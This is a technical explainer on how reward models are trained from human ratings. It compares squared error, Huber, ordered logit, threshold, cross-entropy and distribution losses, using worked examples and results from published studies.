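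In lecture slides on robust statistics, Loh gives reasons to be wary of dropping outliers before fitting. Outliers are hard to recognise without an estimate that is already robust, several of them can hide one another, and wrong rejections distort the remaining data. With ratings of 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0, for example, the subsets (4, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 0) are equally close together, but their means are 3.33 and 0.67.

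The third option subtracts each rater's mean to correct for raters who are generally strict or lenient. In this invented example, two people grade the four wine responses, but each sees only three.

| | A (bleach) | B (dry cleaner) | C (blot and rinse) | D (C plus detergent) | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 1 | – | 3 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Lenient rater | 2 | 3 | – | 5 | 3.33 |
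| Plain average | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | |
| Average after centring, plus 3 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4.5 | |

The plain average scores B and C equally, although B's 3 came from the lenient rater and C's 3 from the strict one. Subtracting each rater's mean and adding back the overall mean of 3 puts C ahead by 0.67, but C should lead by 1, because the lenient rater scored exactly 1 higher on the two responses that both people graded. Centring would give the right lead only if both raters had graded equally good responses on average, and here the strict rater graded C, the better response, while the lenient rater graded B.

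The assumption can fail badly. Someone who happens to receive ten terrible answers and gives each a 1 looks like a very strict rater, and centring turns all ten grades into average ones. Assigning responses at random makes this less likely. A developer can also have raters share some responses and estimate a constant for each rater together with the scores, which gives the full gap of 1 in the example. Many developers also divide by each rater's standard deviation to correct for people who use only the middle of the scale.

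Wang and colleagues put much of their effort into the raters. The original HelpSteer had one rating per response. For HelpSteer2, each rater graded both responses to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to keep the gap between the two scores sensible. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, Llama 3 70B reached 66.1% after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 with the same settings. The 340-billion-parameter model reached 92.0%, the best result on the leaderboard in June 2024. Better labels probably explain some of Llama's improvement, but HelpSteer2 also has different prompts and responses from stronger models.

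### An early comparison with pairwise judgements

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested the raters and the reward models for machine translation. An earlier attempt to improve a translation system with 148,000 star ratings from users of an e-commerce site had failed, and the researchers suspected the ratings were unreliable. They took 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talk transcripts, two for each sentence. Sixteen students graded individual translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose the better of each pair or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether each rater was consistent.

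| Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) | Between raters | Same rater, repeated item |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| 5-point ratings, standardised per rater | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Pairwise judgements | 0.239 | 0.509 |

People often say that comparing is easier than grading, and the students in Kreutzer and colleagues' study did find it slightly easier. They also agreed with themselves more often when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between raters was about equally poor for both tasks at first. It improved for the ratings when Kreutzer and colleagues standardised them by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a correction that can't be applied to pairwise judgements. The agreement scores for the two tasks are not strictly comparable, because they computed alpha on an interval scale for the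 ratings and on an ordinal scale for the pairs.

They then trained one reward model by squared error on the standardised, averaged ratings and another on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. Both networks were small by today's standards. On 1,314 other translations, the rank correlation between a model's scores and the amount of editing needed to match a reference translation was −0.219 for the regression model and −0.131 for the pairwise model. Better translations need less editing, so a more negative correlation is better. Training the translation system on these rewards raised its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 28.1 with the regression model and to 27.8 with the pairwise model.

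Greater rater reliability does not explain the regression model's advantage well. The gap was even wider (−0.257 against −0.131) when the labels came from an automatic metric, which removed human noise. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight most self-consistent graders, agreement between them rose to 0.506, but the correlation improved only to −0.234 and the BLEU score stayed at 28.1. Perhaps a grade carries more information than a choice, or the pairwise model overfitted a tiny dataset. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence about current reward models, and researchers have since compared the two losses on matched data with large language models.

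### Unequal steps between grades

The main objection to squared error is that it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Liddell and Kruschke showed that treating grades as plain numbers can produce differences where there are none, hide real differences and reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ordinal measurements did not solve the problem, so collecting more ratings per response is unlikely to solve it.

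Kruschke (2021), in a supplement to his guidelines for reporting Bayesian analyses, works through two films from the Amazon ratings used in the earlier paper:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First film | 110 | 63 | 52 | 89 | 209 | 3.43 |
| Second film | 71 | 43 | 92 | 147 | 190 | 3.63 |

A t-test on the stars finds that the second film has a significantly higher mean. Kruschke calls this conclusion misleading and prefers an ordered-probit model, in which viewers' opinions of a film form a bell curve and thresholds, the lowest at 1.5 and the highest at 4.5, turn each opinion into a number of stars. For the first film, 21% of the ratings lie below the lowest threshold and 40% above the highest, which gives a bell curve centred at 3.78 with a standard deviation of 2.83. For the second film, the shares are 13% and 35%, the centre is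 3.73 and the standard deviation is 1.99. Kruschke's full fit also uses the middle grades, so its figures will differ somewhat. Under this model, the two films are about equally good, but opinions of the first vary more. Its mean rating is lower because viewers who loved it could give no more than 5 stars.

This criticism only partly applies to reward models. Squared error, like a t-test, works with the mean, and it finds the mean rating correctly even when the ratings are far from normally distributed. The dispute is about whether the mean rating is what the developer wants. In Kruschke's model, many fans of the first film have opinions far above the 5-star threshold, but we cannot confirm from the ratings that those opinions exist. Kruschke claims only that the ordered-probit model is better than treating the stars as normally distributed numbers.

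Developers can reply that they mostly judge reward models by ranking, as RewardBench does, and that ranking often survives unequal steps. The mean grade on a scale of 1 to 5 can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3) + P(y>4)$$

If opinions of every response have the same spread and differ only in their centre, raising the centre raises all four probabilities. The response with the higher centre then always has the higher mean, wherever the thresholds lie. The order can reverse only if the spread differs between responses, as it does between the two films.

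Such reversals do happen. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, gives an example in which the t-test puts one film ahead of another by 0.14 standard deviations and the ordered-probit model puts it behind by 0.20, though the slides acknowledge that the example was cherry-picked. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), a blog post that fits both kinds of model to 30 films, found that they ranked the films quite differently overall. Still, Jones (2021) notes that ordinary regression often loses little when a scale has five or more levels, but also acknowledges recent demonstrations of serious errors.

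For a dataset like HelpSteer2, the harm to ranking is probably small. Wang and colleagues dropped the responses on which people disagreed most, which are the most likely to cause reversals. Public star ratings without such a filter are riskier. But accurate ranking doesn't show that the difference in value between a 4 and a 5 matches the spacing used in the loss, and policy optimisation depends on that difference. A developer who has reason to think the steps are unequal can still use squared error with different targets, such as 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8 in place of 1 to 5. The score then becomes the mean of the converted ratings.

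### Outlying ratings and the Huber loss

Squared error also gives unusual ratings a strong influence on the score. If the score is 4.5, a rating of 1 pulls it down seven times as hard as a rating of 4, because it is 3.5 away rather than 0.5. The rating scale limits this influence, since a rating can be at most 4 away from a score between 1 and 5.

A standard remedy comes from Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), which studied data from a normal distribution contaminated by other values and proposed estimators between the mean and the median. With the error $e = y - s$ and a limit $\delta$ chosen by the developer, the Huber loss is

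$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 \ \text{ if } |e| \le \delta, \qquad L = \delta|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Under the Huber loss, errors up to $\delta$ produce the same correction as the delta rule. Larger errors all produce a correction of the same size, as under the perceptron rule. Suppose five people rate a response 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1. Squared error gives a score of 4, the mean. The Huber loss with $\delta = 1$ gives 4.5, and as $\delta$ shrinks towards zero the score approaches 5, the median. With $\delta = 4$ or more, the Huber loss is the same as squared error for any score on the 1-to-5 scale.

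To limit the influence of single raters, the developer has to apply the Huber loss to the separate ratings. If the developer averages the five ratings first, the 1 pulls the target down to 4, and the loss cannot undo that. It then limits the influence of whole responses that the model predicts badly.

The Huber loss also works poorly when raters are divided. If half give a 1 and half give a 5, every score from 2 to 4 has the same loss when $\delta = 1$, so the data don't determine the score. If 51% give a 5 instead, the score that minimizes the loss is 4.04, and if 51% give a 1, it is 1.96. The mean changes only from 3.04 to 2.96 between these two cases.

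An unusual rating can be correct. Suppose four people give a 5 to a confident answer about wool, and a fifth gives it a 1 because she knows that the recommended product dissolves wool. The Huber loss with $\delta = 1$ raises the score from the mean of 4.2 to 4.75, and keeping only the three ratings that agree most raises it to 5.

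## Learning the thresholds between grades

A developer who doesn't want to fix the distances between grades in advance can estimate them from the ratings. Ordinal regression does this by fitting a score for each response and one set of thresholds for the whole dataset. PRank also learns thresholds, but it updates them only when it predicts the wrong grade. The methods below use smooth losses instead, so a developer can train the thresholds, the linear layer and the language model under it together by gradient descent.

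### The ordered logit

The most common of these models is the ordered logit. Like the ordered-probit model that Kruschke fitted to the film ratings, it treats a rater's impression as a centre, here the score $s$, plus random noise, and thresholds turn the impression into a grade. The ordered logit takes the noise from the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails. With $K$ grades and thresholds $\theta_1 < \theta_2 < \dots < \theta_{K-1}$, this gives

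$$P(y \le k) = \sigma(\theta_k - s), \qquad P(y = k) = \sigma(\theta_k - s) - \sigma(\theta_{k-1} - s)$$

For the lowest grade the last term is 0, and for the top grade $\sigma(\theta_k - s)$ is 1. The loss is $L = -\log P(y = k)$, where $k$ is the grade the rater gave.

Suppose the thresholds on a five-point scale are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a response has a score of 0. The model gives the grades 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.22, 0.46, 0.22 and 0.05. If the rater gives a 4, the likelihood is $\sigma(3) - \sigma(1) = 0.953 - 0.731 = 0.22$ and the loss is 1.51.

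The slope of this loss has a short form. Write $u = \sigma(\theta_k - s)$ and $v = \sigma(\theta_{k-1} - s)$ for the logistic values at the two thresholds around the grade. The logistic function has the slope $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \frac{u(1-u) - v(1-v)}{u - v} = \frac{(u-v)(1-u-v)}{u-v} = 1 - u - v$$

In the example this gives $1 - 0.953 - 0.731 = -0.68$, so training raises the score.

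Since $u$ and $v$ lie between 0 and 1, the slope never exceeds 1 in size. Under squared error the slope is $s - y$, which has no limit. The earlier answer with 20 cleaning steps scored 40 and had a grade of 4, so its slope would be 36.

The slope is zero when $u + v = 1$, which happens when the score is midway between the two thresholds. A grade of 4 therefore moves the score towards 2, the centre of its interval, even if the score is already inside that interval. The top grade has no upper threshold, and its slope is $-\sigma(\theta_4 - s)$. This is always negative, so a 5 never lowers a score, as under PRank. The slope approaches zero as the score rises, and is −0.007 at a score of 8.

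The thresholds move at the same time. In the example, the loss has a slope of 0.89 with respect to the threshold at 1 and −0.20 with respect to the threshold at 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, they move to 0.91 and 3.02, so the interval for grade 4 widens towards the score. Adding the same number to the score and to every threshold changes no probability, so the developer can drop the redundant constant $b$ from the linear layer.

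Learning the thresholds means the developer doesn't have to assume that grades are equally spaced. The unit of the score is set by the raters' noise, which has a standard deviation of about 1.8 units. The distance between two responses' scores therefore reflects how reliably raters tell them apart, which can differ from how much better one of them is. For example, everyone might agree that an answer with a typo is slightly worse than the same answer without it, so the two could get distant scores despite the small difference in quality.

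The ordered logit also assumes the same noise for every response. If half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5, the loss in the example is lowest at a score of 0, where the model predicts that 46% of raters will give a 3. Kruschke's analysis of the two films could separate quality from disagreement because it gave each film its own spread. The standard model predicts only a score for each response, but a developer could have the network predict a spread as well.

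### Near misses and bad misses

Rennie and Srebro (2005), in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, described two losses that need no model of the rater. They start from a penalty $g$ for ordinary two-class problems, which is large when the score is on the wrong side of a threshold and small when it is well on the right side. The immediate-threshold loss applies $g$ only to the thresholds next to the true grade $y$, and the all-threshold loss applies it to every threshold:

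$$L_{\text{IT}} = g(s - \theta_{y-1}) + g(\theta_y - s), \qquad L_{\text{AT}} = \sum_{k<y} g(s - \theta_k) + \sum_{k \ge y} g(\theta_k - s)$$

Shashua and Levin had earlier built both losses with one particular penalty, the hinge $g(u) = \max(0, 1-u)$. Rennie and Srebro generalised them to other penalties, including the logistic $g(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$, and supplied the names. With the logistic penalty and the same thresholds as before, a response with a grade of 4 has these losses, with slopes in brackets:

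| Score | Grade predicted | Ordered logit | Immediate-threshold | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.77 (0) | 0.63 (0) | 0.68 (−0.05) |
| 0 | 3 | 1.51 (−0.68) | 1.36 (−0.68) | 1.72 (−1.00) |
| −2 | 2 | 3.20 (−0.95) | 3.06 (−0.95) | 4.68 (−1.95) |
| −4 | 1 | 5.15 (−0.99) | 5.01 (−0.99) | 9.37 (−2.68) |

A miss by three grades produces 2.7 times the correction of a miss by one under the all-threshold loss, but only about 1.5 times under the other two losses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes the immediate-threshold loss as treating all misclassifications equally, which is roughly true of the corrections for bad misses, but the loss itself still rises from 1.36 to 5.01.

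The slopes for the ordered logit and the immediate-threshold loss are identical, and not only in this example. For any grade between the lowest and the highest,

$$L_{\text{logit}} = L_{\text{IT}} - \log\!\big(1 - e^{-(\theta_y - \theta_{y-1})}\big)$$

The extra term depends only on the gap between the two thresholds, not on the score. It is 0.15 when the gap is 2 and grows without limit as the gap closes, so the ordered logit keeps neighbouring thresholds apart. For given thresholds, the two losses train the scores in exactly the same way.

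The all-threshold loss with the logistic penalty has a different relative. Its slope is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{AT}}}{\partial s} = \Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sigma(s - \theta_k)\Big) - y$$

If $\sigma(s-\theta_k)$ is the chance of a grade above $k$, the part in brackets is the expected grade. So this is the delta rule with the expected grade in place of the score. (Using the perceptron's penalty, $\max(0,-u)$, instead of the logistic one would give PRank's corrections.)

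With enough data and a flexible network, training with the all-threshold loss brings each response's expected grade to its mean rating, just as squared error brings the score itself to the mean rating. The expected grade rises with the score, so the all-threshold loss ranks responses by mean rating, as squared error does. A developer who only wants best-of-n can therefore expect differences between the two losses to come from limited data or imperfect training. The two losses do space the scores differently, which matters for policy optimisation.

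Rennie and Srebro tested linear models on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Least squares missed the true rating by 1.33 stars on average, while the threshold losses all missed by less than 0.8. The all-threshold loss did best on both of their measures, very clearly on one but only marginally on the other ($p < 0.14$). The least-squares error is suspiciously large, because film ratings cluster around 3 and 4, and always predicting 4 would probably miss by less than one star on average. The experiment is good evidence that the all-threshold loss works, but we can't tell much from it about how far that loss beats a well-fitted regression.

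Their suggestion to give each user separate thresholds is also useful for reward models. Suppose a response has a score of 2, and the top threshold is 3 for a strict rater and 1 for a lenient one. Under the ordered logit, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −0.73 if the strict rater gives a 5 and −0.27 if the lenient rater does. Subtracting each rater's mean corrects only for a constant shift, but separate thresholds can also represent someone who gives 4s freely and almost never a 5. Fitting these thresholds requires enough ratings per person and some overlap between the responses people rate.

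### Scores and thresholds that grow together

When every score lies in the correct interval for its grade, the ordered logit and the all-threshold loss have no best solution. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 then always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the number grows.

A response with a grade of 4 and a score of 2 has a likelihood of 0.46 when the neighbouring thresholds are 1 and 3. Doubling the score and thresholds raises the likelihood to 0.76, and multiplying the original values by five raises it to 0.99. The ranking and predicted grades stay the same, but the model becomes more certain. Because the noise in the model has a fixed size, it can represent raters who never seem to err only if the scores and thresholds are very large.

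Contradictory ratings keep the scale of the scores from growing without limit, because a score on the wrong side of a threshold adds more to the loss as the scale grows. But many datasets have only one averaged grade per response, and a large network that sees the same responses several times can learn to fit nearly all of these grades. A policy trained on the resulting scores would then get much larger reward differences only because the reward model was trained for longer.

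The remedy in *Beyond Binary Preferences* is to add a penalty on the thresholds:

$$\text{total loss} = \sum_i L_i + \lambda \sum_k \theta_k^2$$

Suppose the loss is averaged over examples like the one above, and $\lambda = 0.01$. Doubling the scale lowers the average loss by 0.50, from 0.77 to 0.27, but raises the penalty by 0.60, from 0.2 to 0.8, so the total increases by 0.10.

This penalty does not guarantee a finite solution, although the paper says it does. With only two grades, the single threshold can stay at zero, where the penalty is zero, while the scores still grow without limit. On a longer scale, the same can happen to the scores of responses with the lowest and highest grades, because the intervals for those grades are unbounded on one side. Penalising the network's own weights, which developers often do anyway, prevents this.

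Training also has to keep the thresholds in order, since a threshold between 3 and 4 that fell below the one between 2 and 3 would give grade 3 a negative probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* has the model learn the first threshold and the logarithms of the gaps:

$$\theta_1 = \alpha_1, \qquad \theta_k = \theta_{k-1} + e^{\alpha_k}$$

An exponential is always positive, so any values of $\alpha$ give thresholds in the right order, and ordinary gradient descent works. The thresholds −3, −1, 1 and 3 correspond to $\alpha_1 = -3$ and $\alpha_2 = \alpha_3 = \alpha_4 = 0.69$. But the thresholds are now linked. Raising $\alpha_2$ by 0.1 widens the first gap from 2 to 2.21, which moves the second threshold and every later one up by 0.21.

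When the score is far below the correct interval, the likelihood is a difference between two numbers that are both almost 1. With a score of −17 and thresholds at 1 and 3, single precision rounds both numbers to exactly 1, so the computed likelihood is 0 and the loss is infinite instead of about 18. Computing the loss as the immediate-threshold loss plus the gap term avoids this subtraction.

### One probability per grade

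A network can predict a probability for each grade directly, instead of using one score and several thresholds. It converts $K$ outputs, one per grade, into probabilities that sum to 1, and is trained with the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the observed grade. This method makes no assumptions about the spacing between grades or the raters' noise, and it can represent a response that half the raters grade 1 and half grade 5.

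Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the grades. Suppose the correct grade is 4. One model puts 60% on grade 3, 30% on 4 and 10% on 5, while another puts 70% on grade 1 and 30% on 4. The cross-entropy is 1.20 for both. With unlimited data this does no harm, since cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities match the true share of raters who choose each grade. With limited data, a loss that uses the order gets more information from each rating.

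Developers usually turn these probabilities into a single reward by taking the expected grade, $\sum_k k\,p_k$. This again treats the steps between grades as equal, and it confines the reward to the range of the scale, which causes problems in training. But developers can also use the probabilities to assign the grades other values, such as 0 for grade 1 and 6 for grade 3, without refitting the model. With a squared-error model, they have to choose those values before training.

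Yan and colleagues compared these approaches on search results graded from 0 to 4. Every method used the same kind of network, with three hidden layers. The ranking measure, NDCG@10, is 1 when the top ten results are the best ones in the best order.

| | Exact grade, Web30K | NDCG@10, Web30K | Exact grade, Yahoo | NDCG@10, Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, rounded | 55.3% | 0.500 | 50.9% | 0.772 |
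| One probability per grade | 60.2% | 0.503 | 52.6% | 0.772 |
| Ordered logit | 59.5% | 0.495 | 51.6% | 0.769 |
| Separate output for each threshold | 60.1% | 0.505 | 52.4% | 0.770 |

Squared error was worst at predicting the exact grade, but it ranked about as well as the rest. The ordered logit ranked slightly worse than squared error on both datasets. Plain cross-entropy, which ignores the order of the grades, predicted them at least as well as the ordinal methods did. On a third dataset, Istella, 96% of the results have the lowest grade, so always predicting that grade would be about as accurate as any of these methods. These datasets have many thousands of graded queries, and the order might help more with only a few hundred ratings.

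*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gets a probability for each grade from a language model without adding a layer. The model is prompted for a rating from 1 to 9, and its probabilities for those nine digits are rescaled to add up to 1. The reward is the expected rating under these probabilities. Using the most likely digit instead lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, mostly because it produced many ties.

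The model outputs a rating, but its training data are pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The loss is $-\log P(S_c > S_r)$, where $S_c$ and $S_r$ are ratings drawn independently from the model's distributions for the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response has equal chances of a 7 and an 8, and the rejected one has equal chances of a 6 and a 7, the probability is 0.75, because a tie doesn't count. Training pushes the ratings of chosen responses towards 9 and those of rejected responses towards 1. The pairs contain no information about what a 7 means, so the model's ratings are not predictions of what a rater would give.

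The same paper adds coarse labels to give the digits a fixed meaning. A response labelled bad belongs in 1 to 3, a normal one in 4 to 6 and a good one in 7 to 9, and training favours putting probability on digits in the matching range. When a good response is paired with a bad one, a strict version of this rule gives the good response the same credit for a 7 as for a 9. The paper therefore extends the credited region so that training keeps pushing the two ratings apart. Without the extension, accuracy on the correctness part of the PPE benchmark fell by 1.0% to 2.9%.

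The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 130,000 examples. The cleanest test kept the 32-billion-parameter model and replaced the loss with Bradley-Terry, which lowered accuracy by between 1.1% and 2.1%. On a separate role-playing test with the smallest model, the overall scores were:

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry with a margin | Ordinal probabilities | Ordinal probabilities with quality labels |
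|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play only | 63.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Role play and general | 66.3 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 70.2 |

Changing the output from a score to a distribution made very little difference once the Bradley-Terry model had a margin term. The quality labels helped more, though less reliably on general data, where a language model had assigned them with simple manual correction. With those labels, the 32-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks fell from 74.2 to 73.9.

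The paper also reports calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after ordinal training and 5.2% with the quality labels. Training therefore helped, but the comparison did not include a Bradley-Terry model, and the test used the same three quality levels that the best model had trained on.

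WildReward, the reward model fitted to users' follow-up messages, learns from single grades. Peng and colleagues split its four grades into three yes-or-no questions (is the grade above 1, above 2, above 3?) and summed the three cross-entropies. When the predicted probabilities come from one score and three thresholds, this sum is the logistic all-threshold loss.

The original classification had a neutral level between grades 2 and 3. Removing it merged two steps into one, which is a further reason not to assume that the grades in these data are equally spaced.

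The larger of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, while the best conventional model scored 95.1%. The models differ in size and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the loss. Another of their experiments suggests that developers might focus first on correcting labels, which had a far larger effect than any choice of loss in this section. They corrected about 572 labels, 0.3% of the data, in which users had complained about justified refusals. With the corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal rose from 28.5% to 90.4%, while its accuracy on harmless prompts that call for an answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

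### Fitting the whole distribution of ratings

When several people rate each response, a developer can use the shares of each grade as the target. Earth mover's distance compares two such distributions by how much probability has to move and how many grades it has to cross. For ordered grades it is a sum over the thresholds:

$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big| \hat{P}(y \le k) - P(y \le k) \big|$$

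where $\hat{P}$ is the prediction and $P$ the raters' distribution. If every rater gives a 4, the two predictions that had the same cross-entropy of 1.20 are now far apart. The one that was mostly off by a single grade has a distance of 0.7, and the one with 70% on grade 1 has a distance of 2.1. Adding the cross-entropies of the yes-or-no questions, as WildReward does, also separates them, at 1.02 and 3.61.

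Earth mover's distance needs the whole distribution of ratings as its target. If a developer trains on one rating at a time, the prediction with the lowest average loss puts all its probability on the median. For ratings of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, it puts 100% on grade 4, although only one person in five gave that grade. Squaring each difference before adding them fixes this, and both kinds of cross-entropy avoid the problem.

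In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tested whether a model can learn from the text alone how much people will disagree about it. They used three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. Two had three grades and averaged about 4 and 11 raters per item, and the third had five grades and mostly 5 raters per item. They used a small pretrained model to turn each text into numbers, then trained the same network on those numbers with each loss. They repeated every run on five random splits of the data.

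The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual variance of the ratings.

| | Offensive | Hateful | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the variance directly | 0.389 | 0.424 | 0.308 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.307 |
| Earth mover's distance plus error in the mean | 0.386 | 0.445 | 0.303 |
| Sum of yes-or-no cross-entropies | 0.371 | 0.449 | 0.306 |
| KL divergence (ignores the order) | 0.372 | 0.445 | 0.298 |

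KL divergence has the same gradients as ordinary cross-entropy with the raters' shares as targets. It ranks last or close to last among the losses on distributions, but their scores never differ by more than about 0.02. Zhang and Çöltekin write that the version with the error in the mean gives consistently smaller variance errors than KL divergence. In their figures for the toxic dataset, however, its error is larger (1.087 against 1.061), though the gap is small compared with the variation between splits.

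More importantly, the models rarely predicted a strong split between raters, although per-grade probabilities can represent one. Zhang and Çöltekin measure splits with an opposition index, $2 \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}})(1 - P_{\text{mid}})$, which is 1 when half the raters choose the low end and half the high end. For items near 1, the models predicted about 0.4. Strongly split items were rare in training, some of the splits were probably noise, and a rater's politics or experience may not show in the text they rate. A larger language model might handle the rarity better, but it couldn't recover information that isn't in the text.

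### Which grade each loss aims for

A smooth loss stands in for the error the developer wants to reduce, such as the average number of grades by which predictions miss. Statisticians call the stand-in consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a completely flexible model, also minimises the real error. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2017) works out which error each ordinal loss stands in for. The last column applies its results to a response with ratings of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5.

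| Loss | Error it minimises | Grade predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, all-threshold | Average distance in grades | 4, the median |
| Squared error, rounded | Average squared distance | 3, from a mean of 3.4 |
| Immediate-threshold | Share of wrong grades | 5, the most common |

If an ordered logit model matches the raters, then $\sigma(\theta_k - s) = P(y \le k)$, so the score $s$ lies above the threshold $\theta_k$ exactly when fewer than half the ratings are at or below grade $k$. The interval that contains the score therefore corresponds to the median grade.

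The results for the two threshold losses require a convex penalty that slopes downwards at zero and has no corner there. The logistic and hinge penalties meet this condition, but the perceptron's penalty does not because its corner is at zero.

Pedregosa and colleagues also showed that both threshold losses belong to one family, whose members differ only in how much weight they give each threshold. Counting outwards from the true grade, the weights are 1, 0, 0 for the immediate-threshold loss and 1, 1, 1 for the all-threshold loss. Weights of 1, 3, 5 give a new loss that is consistent for squared distance, because their running totals, 1, 4 and 9, are the squares of 1, 2 and 3. This new loss beat least squares on 7 of 9 datasets.

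The theory assumes that the model can choose its thresholds separately for every input. Pedregosa and colleagues note that a shared set of thresholds breaks this assumption, and they give a weaker kind of guarantee for that case. Sharing thresholds can change the predicted grade. With the thresholds fixed at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the ordered logit gives the response rated 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 a score of 1.41, in the interval for grade 4. The immediate-threshold loss has the same slopes and so gives the same score, which means it predicts 4 instead of the 5 expected from the theorem. The all-threshold loss matches the mean rating of 3.4 with a score of 0.83 and predicts 3 instead of the median, 4. A developer who plans to filter responses by predicted grade should check the predictions against held-out ratings, whichever loss is used.

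## When one rating covers a whole sequence of actions

A person training a simulated robot usually watches a clip of a second or two and gives the whole clip one rating. But the algorithm that trains the robot needs a reward for every step, and a clip may contain 50 steps. This mismatch hardly arose in TAMER, because its trainers rated recent single actions, and it doesn't arise for a chatbot reward model that scores only the finished response.

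The usual solution is for the reward model to give each step a reward $r_t$ and for the loss to compare the rating with the sum:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial G} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} h_t$$

The second formula is the update for a linear reward model with inputs $h_t$. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the 50th step counts 61% as much as the first, although raters have no reason to care less about the end of a clip. Apart from this discount, the update weights every step equally, regardless of which step caused the rating.

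Suppose a clip shows two steps of walking and then a fall, and the rater gives it a 1. If the model has one weight for walking and one for falling, both starting at zero, and there is no discount, the delta rule ends at 0.4 for each walking step and 0.2 for the fall. The sum is correct, but the model gives falling a positive reward. A second clip, with three walking steps and a rating of 3, corrects this, because only weights of 1 for walking and −1 for falling fit both ratings. Training therefore requires clips that differ in the steps that matter.

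Developers can avoid the sum if they have a label for every step. *Robometer* (2026), a general reward model for robots, learns to place each video frame in one of ten equal bins of task progress and to predict which of two whole attempts is better. Its progress labels come from expert demonstrations rather than people's ratings.

### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a loss for rated clips, known as RbRL. It has four steps:

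1. Rescale the predicted sums in the batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: $g = (G - G_{\min})/(G_{\max} - G_{\min})$.
2. Sort the clips by $g$ and place boundaries $0 = B_0 \le B_1 \le \dots \le B_n = 1$ so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put in it. If the rater called five clips bad, three okay and two good, the first boundary lies halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest predictions.
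3. Compute a probability for each class $i$, where $k$ is a constant that the developer chooses:

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(g - B_i)(g - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(g - B_j)(g - B_{j+1})}}$$

4. Apply the cross-entropy loss $-\log Q_c$, where $c$ is the class the rater chose.

The second step adapts the boundaries to strict and lenient raters. It matches only the number of clips in each class, so the loss still has to move the right clips into each one.

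White and colleagues write that $Q_i$ is highest at the midpoint of class $i$. That is true of the numerator, but the denominator also depends on $g$. Multiplying out the exponent gives

$$-k(g - B_i)(g - B_{i+1}) = -kg^2 + 2k\,m_i\,g - kB_iB_{i+1}$$

where $m_i$ is the midpoint of class $i$. The term $-kg^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels from the fraction. With the boundaries held fixed, the slope of the loss is then

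$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = 2k\Big(\sum_j Q_j m_j - m_c\Big)$$

This is the delta rule again, with midpoints in place of grades: the average midpoint the model predicts, minus the midpoint of the class the rater chose. For the lowest class the difference is always positive, since an average of all the midpoints must exceed the lowest one. Training therefore pushes these clips down to 0, and by the same argument it pushes the top class up to 1. A class in between can have a resting point inside the range, but where it lies depends on $k$. For five classes of equal width:

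| Class | Midpoint | Resting point, $k = 30$ | Resting point, $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.298 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 0.702 | 1 |
| Top | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

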